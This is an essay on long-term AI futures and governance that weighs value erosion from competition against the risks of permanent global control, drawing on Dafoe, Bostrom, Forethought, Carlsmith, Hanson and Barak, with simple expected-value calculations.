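Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, uses "value erosion" to describe competition leading people to sacrifice things they care about. Dafoe's present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In the long run, the competitors that spread most successfully could lock in bad values. Assadi mentions an extreme case from Bostrom, in which digital minds lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete, and the economy might keep growing with nobody there to enjoy it.

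Assadi notes that value erosion can be an existential catastrophe even if the world stays good, as long as the loss is permanent and drastic. This could easily happen if the best possible futures are far better than merely good ones and competitive success is a poor guide to goodness.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) defends the first of these conditions. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live in peace, choose their own ways of life and cause little suffering to animals. Even this world might miss most of the value that was possible. Its people might treat digital minds as property, or be wrong about what makes a life go well. Their society might also stay small, when a whole galaxy could contain billions of times as much flourishing.

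Forethought suggests treating the value of the future as the product of many factors. If there are ten factors and each reaches 80% of its best level, the future has only about 11% of its maximum value, although averaging the factors would give 80%.

This conclusion depends on how people compare very good outcomes. Forethought calls one future more than twice as good as another if a coin flip between the better one and extinction is preferable to a guarantee of the other. On its view, many futures that seem wonderful are worse than a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Forethought admits this isn't intuitively obvious. Anyone who would refuse such gambles should doubt that a pleasant uncontrolled future would be a catastrophe.

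The evidence on the second condition is mixed. In *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith lists several ways good values could be a handicap. Good agents may refuse to lie or exploit others, they have fragile humans to protect, and they may stop to reflect while others press ahead. But Beren adds to the case that competition can produce good values, observing that many animals show affection, curiosity and anger at cheats. Carlsmith allows that any sufficiently intelligent mind that can model itself may be conscious, but he is less hopeful about kindness to the weak. He thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be so bad that people shouldn't simply accept it.

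Whether value erosion counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how well humanity would otherwise have done. Suppose a well-chosen future is worth 100, an uncontrolled one is worth 10, and humanity has a 10% chance of the first and a 90% chance of the second, for an expected value of 19. If humanity then gets stuck in the uncontrolled future, it loses 9 of those 19 points, or 47%, just short of the 50% threshold that Greaves considers reasonable. With a 20% chance of choosing well, it would have lost 18 of 28 points, or 64%, and the same uncontrolled future would have been an existential catastrophe.

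If only a narrow range of futures is near the best, a permanent government could miss it too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but people build many of them. This is a good reason not to despair, but engineers could learn from crashes and try again, which a government can't do if it makes its first choices permanent.

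### How much control might safety require?

Another argument for control, besides value erosion, comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

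Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
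- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Neither would necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom doesn't try to prove the hypothesis, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

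He asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, then with today's population the police would have to catch about 8,000 people before they acted.

To show what this might take, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1% of world output. But better policing at home wouldn't stop states from attacking one another, so Bostrom thinks general protection would also require global governance strong enough to settle their most dangerous conflicts.

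Waiting for a clear threat before building the surveillance system might not work, because the system would take years to complete and someone could post a recipe for mass destruction online tomorrow.

In his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger governance but not for new dangers. He also says he has seen no data showing that individuals are becoming more destructive, and he quotes Anders Sandberg's estimate that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar. Hanson worries that rules designed for extreme cases will work badly, citing the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law".

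The lack of a trend is reassuring about ordinary weapons, but a single discovery could change that. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) expects people to discover such "recipes for ruin" one day and thinks superintelligent AI would probably speed this up. As a warning, he cites researchers who accidentally made mousepox much deadlier. He doesn't argue in detail that recipes for ruin exist, but he points out that AI that obeys its users would still be dangerous if the user were a doomsday cult.

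Even if Bostrom is right, his argument supports only the ability to stop acts that nearly everyone opposes and to resolve conflicts that could devastate civilization. It does not support controlling what future people value.

### What could permanent control cost?

Bostrom acknowledges that total surveillance carries serious dangers. Despots could use it to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its beliefs. People who knew that someone was always watching might stop saying anything unusual. Even a system that governments built for emergencies and left switched off would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone might later switch it on.

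A bad world government could also be harder to escape than a bad national one. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan, who argues that the rulers of a global totalitarian state would have no outside example of a better way of life and no foreign rivals to keep up with. They might choose stagnation, since it's easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes threaten the regime.

Well-meaning rulers could do lasting harm too. Forethought points out that since farming began, most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery and the subjugation of women. Often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. A world government that had permanently fixed the prevailing values of 1700 would probably have kept both practices. Today's values may contain errors just as serious. Forethought's main candidate for such an error is animal farming, which makes tens of billions of animals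 miserable every year.

A simple calculation shows what people have to weigh. Let a well-controlled future be worth 100 and extinction 0. If an uncontrolled future is worth *u* and a badly controlled one is worth *b*, permanent control is the better bet only if its chance of turning out well is greater than

(*u* − *b*) / (100 − *b*).

| Value of the uncontrolled future | Chance needed if bad control is worth 0 | Chance needed if bad control is worth −50 |
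|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 30 | 30% | 53% |
| 60 | 60% | 73% |

These values are invented, but they show that the choice depends on how bad permanent control could be, as well as how bad competition would be. A tyranny that caused suffering on a huge scale could be much worse than extinction, and even a modest chance of one can outweigh the benefits of control. Someone who thinks competition would leave very little of value, and that bad rulers would at worst waste the future, should be far more willing to risk permanent control.

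The calculation also assumes that an attempt to take control would succeed. Assadi doubts this, because if competition is strong enough to determine the future, efforts to stop it probably won't achieve much. People might then risk tyranny without ending the competition. He suggests that agreements between several powers may be more promising than a world government.

### How one remedy feeds another danger

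In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes a conflict between restricting access to powerful AI to prevent terrorism and giving many people access so that no small group can tyrannize the rest. A measure that reduces one danger can therefore increase the other.

AI officials might not refuse orders as human officials can. To address this, Barak wants courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI that can help them watch the government. He doesn't want to build AI that defies governments when it disapproves of them, because he thinks people should make such decisions. However, giving more people strong AI also creates more chances for misuse.

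Privacy creates a similar problem. If an AI company keeps no record of what its customers do, it can't help a government spy on them, but it may miss someone designing a biological weapon. Barak proposes that only AI monitors, and no humans, read the records, under strict rules about what the monitors may report. This could protect privacy better than human inspection, as long as whoever writes the rules can't secretly change them.

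A pause in AI development could help existing leaders stay ahead. Barak compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entrenched countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. Very intrusive inspections could also concentrate power. Bostrom adds that stronger control at home may make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their citizens.

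Some measures avoid the conflict, though. Vaccines and better air filters protect people from engineered diseases without giving anyone much power over others. Barak was pleasantly surprised that the AI Futures Project's detailed plan for a pause included full transparency about research and wide access to AI.

He wants restrictions to target specific, measurable risks because he thinks a future under a small unelected group would be bad even if everyone were comfortable. This approach suits biological weapons better than value erosion, because a regulator can count orders for dangerous DNA, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether competition is slowly making people less kind.

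### Narrow bans, reversible decisions and delay

People could ban only the most dangerous things, rather than leave the future to competition or control all of it. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make their own. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may work only for a time, but they require much less power than a High-tech Panopticon.

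A narrow ban could also apply to values. Carlsmith discusses forbidding anyone to create "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume. Everyone else could pursue very different goals. But agents may gradually become more like locusts as they start to value power for its own sake. Someone would have to decide where to draw the line and keep enforcing it, and this authority might become too powerful. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would need considerable limits on competition.

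People could also favor reversible decisions. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that there was no cure for progress, and that safety lay in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", as Nielsen recounts. A surveillance law could expire every five years unless legislators renewed it. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system could require permission from several independent parties before it operated. But a surveillance law may still be irreversible in practice, because if the government can use the system to disrupt its opponents, they may never get the votes to end it.

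Delay makes most sense for choices that people can't reverse, such as who owns the resources of space. Forethought warns that the first wave of settlement could claim nearly everything humanity can ever reach. If people wait, they might write a fairer treaty, with a better understanding of what is valuable and how to treat digital minds. But everyone would have to wait, and a long delay would take far more coordination than the brief pauses AI companies tried in 2026.

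Whether to delay permanent control depends on how likely people are to lose the chance to establish it. Suppose control has a 40% chance of turning out well if people establish it now and a 60% chance if they first spend a generation thinking. Suppose also that good control is worth 100, bad control 0 and an uncontrolled future 30. Acting now is then worth 40. Waiting is worth 60 if the chance remains and 30 if competition ends it, so waiting is better if the probability of losing the chance is below two thirds. If losing it meant extinction, also valued at 0, the threshold would be one third. If the agents who eventually decide care less about people than today's decision-makers do, the 60% estimate is too high and waiting is worth less.
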